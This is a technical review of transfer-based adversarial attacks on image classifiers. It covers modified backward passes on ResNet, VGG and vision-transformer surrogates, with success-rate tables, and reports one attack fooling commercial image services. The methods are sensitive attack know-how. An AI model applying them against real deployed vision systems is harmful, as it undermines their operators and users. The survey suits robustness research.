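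The advantage more likely comes from the direction of the perturbation. The fixed product of weight matrices at the top of the surrogate gives each class the same direction in feature space for every image, and networks trained on the same data may share those directions more than they share their masks. If so, the linearity hypothesis would be partly right, because the networks would share a linear classifier beneath nonlinearities that differ between them. Guo and colleagues didn't compare LinBP's gradient with the targets' gradients, so among their results only the transfer rates support this explanation.

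## Smoothed derivatives and searched gradient paths

LinBP gives each ReLU it alters a derivative of 1, whatever the unit's input. An attacker could replace this constant with any other function, and could also change how max-pooling and convolution layers pass gradients back. Later work tried both, first with hand-picked functions and then with an automated search.

### Smooth or linear

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Backpropagating Smoothly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, doubted that LinBP works because it is linear. The true derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as the input crosses zero, and they suspected that removing this jump is what helps. They kept the ordinary forward pass and, on the way back, used the derivative of softplus, a smooth approximation to ReLU. For a unit with input $h$, this derivative is

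$$\sigma(\beta h), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The smoothed derivative is almost the same as ReLU's own derivative when β is large, and nearly constant, as in LinBP, when β is close to zero.

They compared the two rules using I-FGSM on an ImageNet VGG-19, where LinBP needs no rescaling. The table gives the average success rate on six other networks, in per cent, with β = 0.5. The altered ReLUs are in the later part of the network.

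| ReLUs altered | LinBP | Softplus derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| 1 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| 3 | 46.7 | 41.6 |
| 7 | 43.0 | 45.8 |
| 9 | 23.7 | 46.3 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 54.6 |

LinBP outperforms the softplus rule when it alters one or three ReLUs, but its performance drops sharply when it alters nine or more. The softplus rule does best when it alters all 15. On ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05 on the 0–1 scale, the softplus rule averaged 82.4% and LinBP averaged 73.4%. Without rescaling residual modules, the figures were 75.2% and 45.8%. The softplus derivative is always below 1, so it inflates the residual module's gradient less than removing the masks does, which may be why the softplus rule depends less on rescaling.

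Zhang and colleagues conclude that LinBP's success is not evidence for the linearity hypothesis. Their own explanation, smoothness, doesn't fit the table well either. A constant derivative is as smooth as a function can be, yet it did worst when it covered the most layers. The softplus derivative, unlike the constant one, still depends on how active each unit was, and this may be what matters. With β = 0.5, a unit with input −1 passes back 38% of its gradient and a unit with input 2 passes back 73%.

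They don't say how many images they used, but nearly all their success rates are whole percentages, which would fit a test set of only 100. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, though the 37-point gap in the last row is too large to be chance.

### The gradient truncation hypothesis

ReLU and max-pooling truncate the gradient by putting zeros into the backward pass. Wang, Tong and He hypothesized that this truncation weakens the link between the input gradient and the loss, and so reduces transfer. They tested this on ResNet-50 in three ways. They randomly masked extra gradient entries between two stages of the network, replaced random zeros in the ReLU derivative with ones, and did the same for the max-pooling derivative.

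The table gives average success rates, in per cent, over nine targets, three of which had ensemble adversarial training, with ε = 8/255. The averages come from the paper's detailed figures, which appear to be for MI-FGSM.

| Probability of changing an entry | Extra masking | ReLU zeros restored | Max-pooling zeros restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| 0.1 | 26.6 | 28.5 | 29.7 |
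| 0.3 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 30.8 |
| 0.5 | 25.2 | 32.4 | 29.2 |
| 0.9 | 20.1 | 32.3 | 26.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 32.3 | 26.0 |

Extra masking lowers transfer, as the hypothesis predicts, but masking half the entries reduces it by only 1.5 points. Random masking is also a weak test of the hypothesis, because the layers below the mask act linearly on the gradient. Averaged over random masks, the input gradient therefore keeps its direction and only shrinks. Random masking adds noise, whereas a ReLU always blocks the same units for a given image.

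Replacing the zeros in the ReLU's derivative with ones is a better test, and it supports the hypothesis. Wang, Tong and He report that the attacks did best when every zero was replaced, which is LinBP's rule. In their detailed figures, though, the gain levels off once about half the zeros are replaced, so replacing the rest adds nothing.

For max-pooling, transfer peaks at a probability of 0.2 to 0.3 and then falls. Wang, Tong and He write that it stays above the ordinary attack throughout, but the average returns to its starting point at about 0.8 and ends slightly lower. Restoring every zero lowered success on the six ordinary networks from 33.5% to 29.8% but raised it on the three adversarially trained ones from 13.0% to 18.2%. With PGD as the base attack, a probability of 0.3 left the average unchanged at 17.6%. The attacker evidently has to choose where the gradient goes as well as let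 more of it through a pooling layer.

### Backward Propagation Attack

Wang, Tong and He's attack replaces both derivatives and leaves the forward pass alone. For ReLU, it uses the derivative of SiLU, another smooth activation function, which computes $z\,\sigma(z)$:

$$\frac{\partial z_{i+1}}{\partial z_i} = \sigma(z_i)\,\big(1 + z_i\,(1 - \sigma(z_i))\big)$$

This derivative is 0.5 at zero, close to 1 for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones. In between, it rises to about 1.10 near an input of 2.4 and dips to about −0.10 near −2.4, so a unit with a moderately negative input passes back a small gradient with its sign reversed.

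For max-pooling, each position in a window $w$ gets a share of the gradient according to a softmax with temperature coefficient $t$:

$$\frac{e^{t z_j}}{\sum_{v \in w} e^{t v}}$$

The shares in a window sum to 1, as they do in ordinary max-pooling. If a position belongs to several overlapping windows, the attack adds its shares. In the window from the first section, with values 3, 1, 0 and 2, the shares at $t = 1$ are 64%, 9%, 3% and 24%. At $t = 10$, the 3 gets nearly 100%, as in ordinary backpropagation, so a coefficient that high makes a difference only where the values in a window are close together. At $t = 0$, every position gets an equal share, as in average pooling.

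The toy block from the first section shows how conservative the SiLU rule is. Its hidden values are −1 and 2, and its skip connection passes back $(1, 1)$. The table shows the factor each rule applies to each hidden unit and the resulting input gradient.

| Rule for the ReLU | Factor at −1 | Factor at 2 | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | (−1, −1) |
| LinBP, without rescaling | 1 | 1 | (0, −3) |
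| Softplus derivative, β = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.73 | (−0.08, −1.22) |
| SiLU derivative | 0.07 | 1.09 | (−1.11, −1.33) |

For the last row, multiplying the gradient at the hidden layer, $(1, -2)$, by the two factors gives $(0.07, -2.18)$. Multiplying by $A^\top$ gives $(-2.11, -2.33)$, and the skip connection adds $(1, 1)$. The result is close to the ordinary gradient and has the same signs, so a sign attack on this block would not change. The inactive unit is so far below zero that it has little effect. A unit at −0.1 would have passed back 45% of its gradient, so the rule mainly affects units near the threshold, which are the most likely to be active in another network.

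### What each replacement contributes

Wang, Tong and He tested the two replacements separately on ResNet-50, with ten steps and ε = 8/255. These are average success rates over the nine targets, in per cent:

| Backward pass | PGD | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.6 | 26.9 |
| SiLU derivative only | 31.0 | 40.1 |
| Softmax pooling only | 21.7 | 34.4 |
| Both | 37.1 | 47.0 |

The SiLU derivative contributes more than the pooling change, but ResNet-50 has many ReLUs and only one max-pooling layer, so the pooling change has a large effect for a single layer. It also accounts for most of the attack's lead over LinBP. With PGD, LinBP averaged 29.3%, only 1.7 points below the SiLU derivative alone, and softmax pooling added another six points. It is therefore unclear how much the exact shape of the ReLU replacement matters, particularly as Wang, Tong and He didn't compare SiLU's derivative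 with softplus's simpler derivative.

Adding the skip gradient method on top of both changes raised the PGD average from 37.1% to 44.5%, which suggests that truncation and path length are at least partly separate problems.

Wang, Tong and He also proposed a direct measure of the link between gradient and loss, called relevance. It is the rise in loss after a step along the gradient, divided by the step size. Over 1,000 images on ResNet-50, relevance was 149 with the ordinary gradient and 241 with their modified one. These figures are hard to compare because relevance doesn't correct for the gradient's length. For a very small step, relevance equals the dot product of the true gradient and the vector the attacker uses, so a modified vector can score higher than the true gradient only if it is longer. With a larger step, a higher score could reflect a better direction, but they don't give the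 step size.

### Settings and inconsistencies

The attack has two settings, the ReLU at which the changes begin and the coefficient $t$. Altering only the last ReLU improved transfer a good deal. Altering more ReLUs helped further on most targets but slightly hurt transfer to a few, such as PNASNet. Wang, Tong and He settled on the last eight residual blocks, as Guo and colleagues had for LinBP. For ResNet-50, success improved as $t$ increased to about 10, while for VGG-19 they used $t = 1$. They chose the starting layer by its success on all nine targets, and their curves for $t$ also show success on targets. A real attacker wouldn't see these results.

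Some of the paper's figures are questionable. In the appendix, the results for diverse input and another attack are identical in all 45 cells, so at least one set must be a copying error. The paper's LinBP results on CIFAR-10 also conflict with those of Guo and colleagues, who gained more than 27 points by using LinBP with I-FGSM on VGG-19. With the same kind of surrogate and three kinds of target, and nearly the same budget, Wang, Tong and He found that LinBP raised PGD's average only from 65.1% to 66.8%, while their own attack reached 72.6%. Zhang and colleagues found that LinBP on VGG-19 is very sensitive to the number of ReLUs altered, so a poor choice of layers could explain the difference. It may also have inflated the attack's margin over LinBP on VGG surrogates.

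### Targeted attacks

For targeted attacks, Wang, Tong and He ran 300 steps with a loss that directly raises the score of the chosen class. The averages over the nine targets, in per cent, were:

| Surrogate and base attack | Ordinary | LinBP | Backward Propagation Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD | 1.3 | 5.8 | 9.8 |
| ResNet-50, MI-FGSM | 0.6 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| VGG-19, PGD | 2.1 | 1.8 | 10.0 |

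The relative gains are large, but the success rates are still low, partly because ε is half the usual budget. The best single result from ResNet-50 was 23.8%, against DenseNet. No adversarially trained target predicted the chosen label more than 2.5% of the time. On VGG-19, LinBP did slightly worse than the ordinary gradient. Wang, Tong and He suggest that setting every derivative to 1 makes the gradient imprecise. That explanation would also fit LinBP's failure in Guo and colleagues' targeted attacks from Inception-v3. The SiLU derivative keeps more of the activation pattern.

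### Turning the backward pass into a search problem

Every method described so far uses a hand-designed rule, often with a single factor for the whole network. In *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2023) gave each module its own factor and used an algorithm to choose them all. They also extended the approach to convolutions, which earlier methods had not modified.

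Their device for convolutions, SkipConv, splits each kernel $k$ into two parts, $I$ and $k - I$. Here $I$ is a 1×1 kernel with every weight equal to 1, padded with zeros to the size of $k$. The two parts together give the same output as before. On the way back, the attack multiplies the gradient through $k - I$ by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the layer passes gradients back as if its kernel were

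$$I + \gamma\,(k - I) = \gamma k + (1 - \gamma) I$$

Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary gradient. Xu and colleagues describe $I$ as a skip connection, but unlike the identity connection of a ResNet, it adds up all the input channels at each position and sends every channel the same gradient in the backward pass. If an output channel weights two input channels by 0.4 and −0.2, setting γ = 0.5 changes the backward weights to 0.7 and 0.4, which reverses the sign of the second channel's gradient. Trained weights are usually much smaller than 1, so the uniform part dominates even with moderate decay.

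The method uses a version of LinBP for activations, with an estimate of the rescaling factor that takes less computation, and the skip gradient method for residual blocks, with a separate decay factor in each block. These choices form a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way routes from the loss back to the image, and the factors set the weight of each route.

The attacker then searches for good factors using a validation model, a second network they hold. Each trial has three steps:

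1. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to pick promising settings, proposes a set of factors.
2. The attacker makes one-step adversarial images on the surrogate with those factors.
3. The share of these images that fool the validation model becomes the score for that set.

After 2,000 trials, the attacker keeps the best set and uses it for the full iterative attack.

### Is one step enough to score a path?

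Scoring paths with one attack step instead of ten saves most of the computation, but it assumes that both scores rank the paths in the same order. Xu and colleagues compared two paths whose success rates differed by five points and found a gap at every number of steps from one to ten, but one pair of paths is weak evidence. In Guo and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the skip gradient method lowered the transfer of one-step FGSM but raised that of I-FGSM, so a one-step score would have ruled out a change that helps an iterative attack.

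The scores are also noisy. Xu and colleagues used 256 images per trial, which by the significance test in their appendix is enough to distinguish two paths whose success rates differ by about nine percentage points in the worst case. The real comparison is somewhat more precise because both paths are tested on the same images. Still, the best of 2,000 noisy scores will be partly due to luck, and the winning path probably isn't the best one in the graph. The search only has to find a good path, and the results suggest that it did.

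### Gains and cost

The table compares the searched path with three other attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images, using VGG-19 as the validation model. The intrinsic adversarial attack, an earlier method, replaces ReLU with softplus and rescales residual modules, using Bayesian optimisation to set the amount of each change. The columns give average success rates (%) over five ordinary convolutional targets (conv.), a vision transformer (ViT) and three targets with ensemble adversarial training (adv.).

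| Attack | ResNet-152: conv. | ViT | adv. | DenseNet-201: conv. | ViT | adv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 28.4 | 5.1 | 9.6 | 37.9 | 6.5 | 14.6 |
| Skip gradient method | 58.1 | 11.7 | 26.7 | 64.6 | 17.7 | 36.2 |
| Intrinsic adversarial attack | 76.6 | – | 36.0 | 87.2 | – | 53.7 |
| Searched path | 84.3 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 90.4 | 51.7 | 69.9 |

The lead over the intrinsic adversarial attack is modest on ordinary convolutional networks, at about eight and three points, but larger on the adversarially trained ones, at about 16 points. The large gain on the vision transformer is the most surprising result, since neither the surrogates nor the validation model use attention. Xu and colleagues took the other methods' figures from the original papers, whose settings differ in places, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

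An attacker who has VGG-19 could also attack it together with the surrogate. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, that ensemble averaged 35.5% on the same five convolutional targets, and a more refined ensemble method reached 46.7%, both far below the searched path. But these ensembles used ordinary gradients, and adding the skip gradient method or LinBP would have made them stronger baselines.

In a separate test with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the search averaged 48.2% over all targets when it could adjust only the residual blocks, 65.9% with only SkipConv and 83.9% with everything. Random factors gave 29.4%, so most paths in the graph are poor and the search is needed to find good ones. The factors it found were much smaller in the last layers, so the attack makes little use of those layers' own weights. This fits the earlier finding that LinBP works best at the end of the network. In the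 middle layers, the factors followed no clear pattern.

Xu and colleagues report that a search takes about 20 times as much computation as a ten-step attack on 1,000 images. If all 2,000 trials had used all 256 images, the search would have needed 512,000 gradients, or about 51 times as many as the attack. The difference is probably because their search gives less computation to unpromising trials. The attacker runs the search once per surrogate, so its share of the total computation falls as the number of attacked images grows. The search takes about four times as much computation as an attack on 5,000 images, but only about a fifth as much as an attack on 100,000.

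### Does the path depend on the validation model?

A path tuned to fool VGG-19 might work only on networks like VGG-19. Xu and colleagues repeated the search for ResNet-50 with four other validation models, including ResNet-50 itself. Average success rates, in per cent:

| Validation model | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 87.8 | 60.5 | 80.4 |
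| Inception-v3 | 91.1 | 63.9 | 83.7 |
| VGG-19 | 90.4 | 66.6 | 83.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.1 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.0 | 72.5 | 88.2 |

The choice of validation model shifts the overall average by less than eight points, and even the worst option does far better than a random path. (The paper's text lists DenseNet-201 where its table has DenseNet-121.) Scoring paths on the surrogate still works, so an attacker with only one network could run the search. Xu and colleagues think the one-step score acts as regularisation because it is too crude for the search to overfit to. A path also has only one number per module, which limits how closely it can fit a particular validation model.

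The evidence is limited because Inception-v3 is both a validation model and a target, which may inflate its results. The validation models are also all convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and the adversarially trained targets all use the older ensemble defence. The 50% success rate on a vision transformer is the best evidence that a path transfers to a very different architecture.

### After 2023

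Work that changes only the backward pass of convolutional surrogates seems to have slowed since then. Apart from the extended skip gradient work, such methods from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. The convolutional methods listed after the Backward Propagation Attack in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues instead tune the surrogate's weights during the attack, add noise to its feature maps, retrain it, or fine-tune it to agree with a second network. The benchmark, which has the same first author as the Backward Propagation Attack, gives that attack an average success rate of 66.5%, against 46.6% for LinBP, over 13 models that include the surrogate itself. It doesn't include path search, so LinBP's two successors still haven't been compared under the same conditions.

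Much of the newer work concerns vision transformers, to which these replacements don't directly apply. Wang, Tong and He note that their attack may not apply to networks without ReLU and max-pooling, and suggest modifying the derivative of the softmax in attention instead. Xu and colleagues likewise left transformer modules to future work.

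## Changing gradients in vision transformer surrogates

A vision transformer has skip connections like those of a ResNet, but it has no ReLU or max-pooling layers and almost no convolutions. The skip gradient method therefore works on a transformer surrogate with little change, while linear backpropagation and its successors have far fewer layers to modify. Since 2021, several groups have designed backward passes for the attention module, which convolutional networks lack.

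### The transformer block

Each of the 12 blocks in ViT-B contains an attention module followed by a feed-forward module (often called the MLP), and each module has a skip connection around it. Every block processes 197 tokens, one for each of the 196 image patches and one for classification.

An attention head multiplies the tokens $Z$ by three weight matrices, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. It then computes

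$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D}}\right), \qquad Z' = AV$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $D$ is the length of each query. Row $i$ of the attention map $A$ holds the weights with which token $i$ averages all the values.

The feed-forward module uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The Backward Propagation Attack replaces ReLU's derivative with SiLU's, which is already similar to GELU's, so the same replacement would change little here. In the attention module, by contrast, both factors of $AV$ depend on the image, so the gradient passes back through each.

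Some attacks designed for convolutional networks also do badly on transformers. The translation-invariant attack smooths the input gradient, which relies on the classifier treating shifted copies of an image alike, and transformers do this much less than convolutional networks. When Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) added this smoothing to I-FGSM on transformer surrogates in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, success fell on all eight transformer targets. The skip gradient method did much better, which they thought was because it doesn't depend on anything specific to convolutions.

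### The skip gradient method in a transformer

Because each block has two skip connections, it behaves like two residual blocks in a row. Write $a$ for the derivative of the attention module and $m$ for that of the feed-forward module. With a decay factor γ on both, the block's derivative is

$$(1 + \gamma m)(1 + \gamma a) = 1 + \gamma a + \gamma m + \gamma^2 m a$$

The path through both modules has weight γ², a path through one module has weight γ, and the path that uses only skip connections has weight 1. Wang, Mo and colleagues use γ = 0.6, so these weights are 0.36, 0.6 and 1. ViT-B has 24 modules. If every path had a gradient of the same size, the average path would cross 12 modules without the decay and 9 with it.

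The table gives their success rates in per cent, first without the decay and then with it, on ViT-B with ε = 16/255 and ten steps. SIA transforms each image block differently, and RFA uses a slightly robust surrogate. Token Gradient Regularization and Virtual Dense Connection are transformer methods discussed below. The last three targets are transformers, though Visformer-S replaces many of its transformer layers with convolutional ones.

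| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | ConViT-B | TNT-S | Visformer-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16.3 → 21.0 | 8.0 → 10.3 | 17.1 → 22.7 | 26.0 → 32.6 | 7.3 → 10.5 |
| SIA | 47.4 → 56.7 | 28.2 → 36.5 | 51.2 → 61.3 | 68.4 → 78.1 | 35.0 → 45.9 |
| RFA | 40.1 → 46.7 | 26.6 → 31.6 | 57.6 → 60.0 | 61.6 → 68.1 | 30.1 → 34.1 |
| Token Gradient Regularization | 26.0 → 30.4 | 12.9 → 14.6 | 26.7 → 27.2 | 39.5 → 41.0 | 12.8 → 13.1 |
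| Virtual Dense Connection | 20.1 → 24.1 | 10.1 → 11.9 | 22.5 → 24.7 | 31.9 → 36.0 | 10.1 → 11.6 |

The decay raises PGD's success rate by only two to seven points, compared with eight to eleven for SIA. But relative to the success rate without the decay, PGD gains more than SIA on four of the five targets and about as much on ResNet-152. PGD's gains in points are small because plain PGD transfers so badly from ViT-B. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the same decay raised PGD's success rate against VGG-16 by almost 14 points.

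The method also works when the surrogate is MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with more feed-forward layers but keeps the skip connections. With this surrogate, the decay raised the success rate of the diverse input attack by 10.4 points against ConViT-B and 7.3 against VGG-16, so the benefit doesn't depend on attention.

### Pay No Attention

Wei and colleagues' method, Pay No Attention, treats the attention map $A$ as a constant in the backward pass. By the product rule, the derivative of $AV$, where $V$ is the matrix of values, has one term for the change in $V$ and another for the change in $A$. The attack keeps the first term and sets the second to zero. It leaves the forward pass unchanged and has no hyperparameters to tune.

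The second part can reverse the sign of the gradient, as a small example shows. Take two tokens that are single numbers, 2 and 1, and let each token serve as its own query, key and value. The first token's scores are 2 × 2 = 4 and 2 × 1 = 2, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Its output is 0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × 1 = 1.88. Now raise the second token by a small amount $h$. Since that token has weight 0.12, the output gains $0.12h$ directly. But the second token's score also rises, which moves $0.21h$ of weight from the value 2 to the value 1 and lowers the output by $0.21h$. The true derivative is about −0.09, while Pay No Attention gives +0.12. An attacker who wants a larger output would therefore lower the second token with the true gradient and raise it with the modified one.

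The true gradient is accurate for this surrogate, but Wei and colleagues hypothesize that how a network's attention shifts is specific to that network, while the features in the values are more widely shared. They also argue that the change makes the patches' perturbations less dependent on one another, which the game-theoretic account of transfer associates with better transfer.

They first tested this by splitting ViT-B's 12 attention modules into three groups of four and trying all eight combinations of keeping or dropping the attention gradients. Average success fell as the attack used more of these gradients. Dropping all of them raised it to 42.47%, from 29.92% according to the paper's text or 26.97% according to its ablation table.

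The published attack also perturbs a random 130 of the 196 patches at each step (PatchOut) and adds a loss term that rewards large perturbations. Neither change alters the surrogate, so the ablation is needed to isolate the effect of the backward pass. The ablation used I-FGSM on ViT-B with ε = 16, and the figures are average success rates in per cent.

| Added to I-FGSM | Transformer targets | Convolutional targets | Adversarially trained convolutional targets |
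|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.0 | 10.6 | 5.5 |
| Pay No Attention | 42.5 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| PatchOut and the loss term | 48.8 | 24.6 | 14.7 |
| All three | 59.2 | 36.2 | 23.9 |

Pay No Attention is the strongest of the three changes on its own, and it still adds 10 to 12 points on ordinary targets when combined with the other two. On adversarially trained targets, however, the full attack without momentum did only slightly better than MI-FGSM alone, with success rates of 22.4% and 21.5% averaged over four transformer surrogates.

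### Token Gradient Regularization

Pay No Attention discards all of the gradient that flows back through the attention map. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) removes much less of it, and also changes gradients elsewhere in the block. Its premise is that a few tokens with extreme gradients make the gradient vary too much inside the network, and that these extremes belong to features specific to the surrogate.

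Their method changes gradients at three places in each block: the layer that produces the queries, keys and values, the attention map, and the feed-forward module. In the first and last, it sets the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest token gradients in each channel to zero. In the attention map, it finds the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest gradients for each head and sets their entire rows and columns to zero. The method uses $k=1$, which with 197 tokens removes about 1% of the entries in a channel and 2% of an attention map.

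The attack also multiplies the gradient by 0.25 at the attention map and the feed-forward module, and by 0.75 at the queries, keys and values. Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce variance, but it also acts as a decay like the one in the skip gradient method. A gradient that returns through the attention map is multiplied by both 0.25 and 0.75, or about 0.19 in total, while one that returns through the values is multiplied by 0.75 and one that returns through the skip connection is unchanged. This overlap may be why adding the skip gradient method to Token Gradient Regularization helped so little on most targets in Wang, Mo and colleagues' tests.

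The next table averages the success rates in Zhang, Huang and colleagues' detailed results, leaving out attacks on the surrogate itself. All the attacks include momentum and run for ten steps with ε = 16. PiT-B is a transformer with pooling layers. "Adv." refers to three convolutional networks trained with ensemble adversarial training.

| Attack | ViT-B: transformers | Conv. | Adv. | PiT-B: transformers | Conv. | Adv. |
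|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.9 | 29.0 | 19.5 | 36.7 | 32.0 | 17.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 62.4 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 51.1 | 44.2 | 33.3 |
| Skip gradient method | 58.9 | 27.8 | 17.7 | 61.6 | 44.1 | 21.0 |
| Pay No Attention | 62.8 | 38.8 | 26.3 | 63.9 | 54.6 | 30.3 |
| Token Gradient Regularization | 69.8 | 42.7 | 29.3 | 78.7 | 68.0 | 39.3 |

Token Gradient Regularization does best in every column, but its lead depends on the surrogate. With PiT-B as the surrogate, it beats Pay No Attention by 13 points on ordinary convolutional targets. With ViT-B, it beats VMI-FGSM, which doesn't modify the surrogate, by only 1.4 points on the same targets. However, Token Gradient Regularization needs many fewer gradient computations than VMI-FGSM.

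Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that the skip gradient method did not improve transfer to convolutional targets when the surrogate was ViT-B. With Visformer-S as the surrogate, it lowered average transfer to other transformers from 42.5% to 37.3%. Wang, Mo and colleagues found gains on every target. The two groups may have decayed gradients in different modules. Zhang, Huang and colleagues follow the settings of Wei and colleagues, who describe a decay of 0.5 on the feed-forward modules when they combine the skip gradient method with their own.

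Zhang, Huang and colleagues support their explanation by measuring the gradient's variance inside ViT-B. The variance grew as the gradient propagated back towards the image, and averaged 38.7 for MI-FGSM, 19.1 for VMI-FGSM and 4.4 for their attack. Much of that drop could come from the scaling alone, since multiplying a gradient by 0.25 divides its variance by 16. Varying $k$ gives better evidence. Transfer rose when $k$ went from 0 to 1 and fell once it passed 3, so removing a few extremes seems to help.

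They also applied the method at one place at a time in ViT-B. Attack success on convolutional targets rose from 29.0% to 38.1% when the method was applied at the attention map, to 33.7% at the queries, keys and values, and to 30.0% at the feed-forward module. The attention map mattered most, as Wei and colleagues also found.

### Adding paths and tuning by layer

In *Improving the Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers with Virtual Dense Connection*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) first scaled down the gradient of one component at a time and found that the gradient through the skip connections affected transfer most. They concluded that gradients from deeper blocks help transfer, so they added extra paths for those gradients in the backward pass.

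A network can gain a new gradient path without changing its predictions. If it adds some quantity $u$ to a layer and subtracts $[u]$, the same quantity treated as a constant, the forward pass stays the same, but gradients can also flow back through $u$. Virtual Dense Connection rewrites the surrogate with additional connections of this kind, which carry gradients back from the attention maps and feed-forward modules of deeper blocks without changing the output.

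Zhang, Huang and colleagues report that Virtual Dense Connection improves on the best earlier attacks by 8.2% between transformers and 7.2% from transformers to convolutional networks. But in Wang, Mo and colleagues' ViT-B tests, it did worse on all ten targets than both the older Token Gradient Regularization and plain PGD with the skip gradient decay, though PGD's lead was always less than a point. Their set-up may not suit every method equally, since it gives much lower success rates than the earlier papers do. Token Gradient Regularization, for example, reached 73.1% on TNT-S in its own paper and 39.5% in theirs. Still, theirs is the only independent comparison, and it gives little reason to prefer Virtual Dense Connection's more elaborate backward pass.

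*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer* (Ming et al., 2024) combines the earlier ideas. The attack cuts off the attention gradient only in the deep layers, adjusts the remaining token gradients within and across layers, and chooses which patches to leave out partly by feature importance. Ming et al. report an average improvement of 10.1% over earlier attacks and a best average of 58.3% on three defended convolutional networks. Because the attack also changes the input, the changes to the backward pass account for only part of the improvement.

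### Refining tokens in the forward pass

Work from 2025 has moved towards the forward pass. The random weighting of attention maps that Ren and colleagues proposed is one half of their attack. The other half, momentum token embedding, involves no randomness. It replaces the output $E_t$ of every attention and feed-forward module at step $t$ with a running total:

$$\hat{E}_t = \eta\,\hat{E}_{t-1} + s\,E_t$$

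For ViT-B, $\eta$ is 0.3 and $s$ is 0.8. Ren and colleagues argue that the image passes through poor local optima during the attack, which corrupts the tokens, and that averaging over earlier steps steadies them.

The total from earlier steps is a constant in the backward pass, so the formula multiplies the gradient through each module by 0.8. If accumulation happens before the skip connection is added, this scaling is the skip gradient method with γ = 0.8. If the tokens changed little between steps, the module's output would settle at 0.8/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.14 times its normal size. The attack therefore combines mild gradient decay with slightly enlarged module outputs, and Ren and colleagues didn't test the two effects separately.

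The table gives average success rates (%) for two surrogates, calculated from their detailed results. All the attacks use momentum with ε = 16. DeiT-B has much the same design as ViT-B but was trained differently. Gradient normalization scaling, a 2024 refinement of Token Gradient Regularization, rescales gradients instead of deleting the extremes.

| Attack | ViT-B: transformers | ViT-B: conv. | DeiT-B: transformers | DeiT-B: conv. |
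|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.6 | 50.2 | 76.8 | 66.8 |
| Pay No Attention with PatchOut | 72.1 | 65.5 | 79.7 | 72.5 |
| Token Gradient Regularization | 77.6 | 76.2 | 89.9 | 84.2 |
| Gradient normalization scaling | 80.0 | 74.6 | 89.1 | 81.1 |
| Random weighting and momentum tokens | 84.7 | 83.8 | 92.2 | 87.9 |

Ren and colleagues' attack has the best result in every column. The 84.3% that their text reports as its average on convolutional targets, with ViT-B as the surrogate, is the average over all twelve targets. With the same surrogate, momentum tokens alone reached 78.4% on transformers and 79.6% on convolutional networks, slightly better than Token Gradient Regularization. The choice of surrogate matters about as much as the choice of method. Plain MI-FGSM on DeiT-B does nearly as well against transformers as Token Gradient Regularization on ViT-B.

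To compare forward and backward changes more directly, Ren and colleagues restricted each method to the same five blocks of ViT-B. The average success rate was 50.9% for MI-FGSM, 60.6% with the attention gradient removed, 63.2% with Token Gradient Regularization and 80.3% with random weighting. The comparison favours random weighting because they had chosen the five blocks for that method, but the wide gap suggests that varying what the surrogate computes improves transfer more than filtering the gradient of a fixed computation.

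Ren and colleagues tuned the blocks and the factors separately for each surrogate and showed how sensitive the attack's success is to both, but a real attacker couldn't tune on the targets. In tests with only 50 images, the attack also fooled two commercial image services on 86% and 80% of images.

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Restructure Embedded Patches*, rearranged the embedded patches so that attention connected a greater variety of them. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, used ensembles of transformers and modified the member networks instead of trying to weight their outputs better.

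### Transfer between transformers and convolutional networks

Wei et al. and Zhang, Huang et al. found that adversarial images made on transformers transfer much less well to convolutional networks than to other transformers. Ren et al. found almost no difference when they used ViT-B as the surrogate. MI-FGSM's success rate was 51.6% on transformers and 50.2% on convolutional networks. The choice of targets probably explains much of this discrepancy. The earlier papers used Inception networks and a 152-layer ResNet, while Ren et al. included VGG-16, ResNet-18 and a MobileNet, which are shallower or smaller.

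Wang, Mo and colleagues attacked the same ten targets from both kinds of surrogate, which makes it fairer to compare the two directions. The averages below, in per cent, cover seven convolutional targets and the three transformers from the first table.

| Attack | ResNet-50 to conv. | ResNet-50 to transformers | ViT-B to conv. | ViT-B to transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.9 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 16.8 |
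| SIA | 69.5 | 21.2 | 34.1 | 51.5 |
| SIA with skip gradient | 77.8 | 32.6 | 42.5 | 61.8 |

Attacks transfer less well between model families than within one, and they transfer worst from convolutional networks to transformers. The averages understate the difficulty, because ResNet-50 did far worse against ConViT-B than against the other two transformers.

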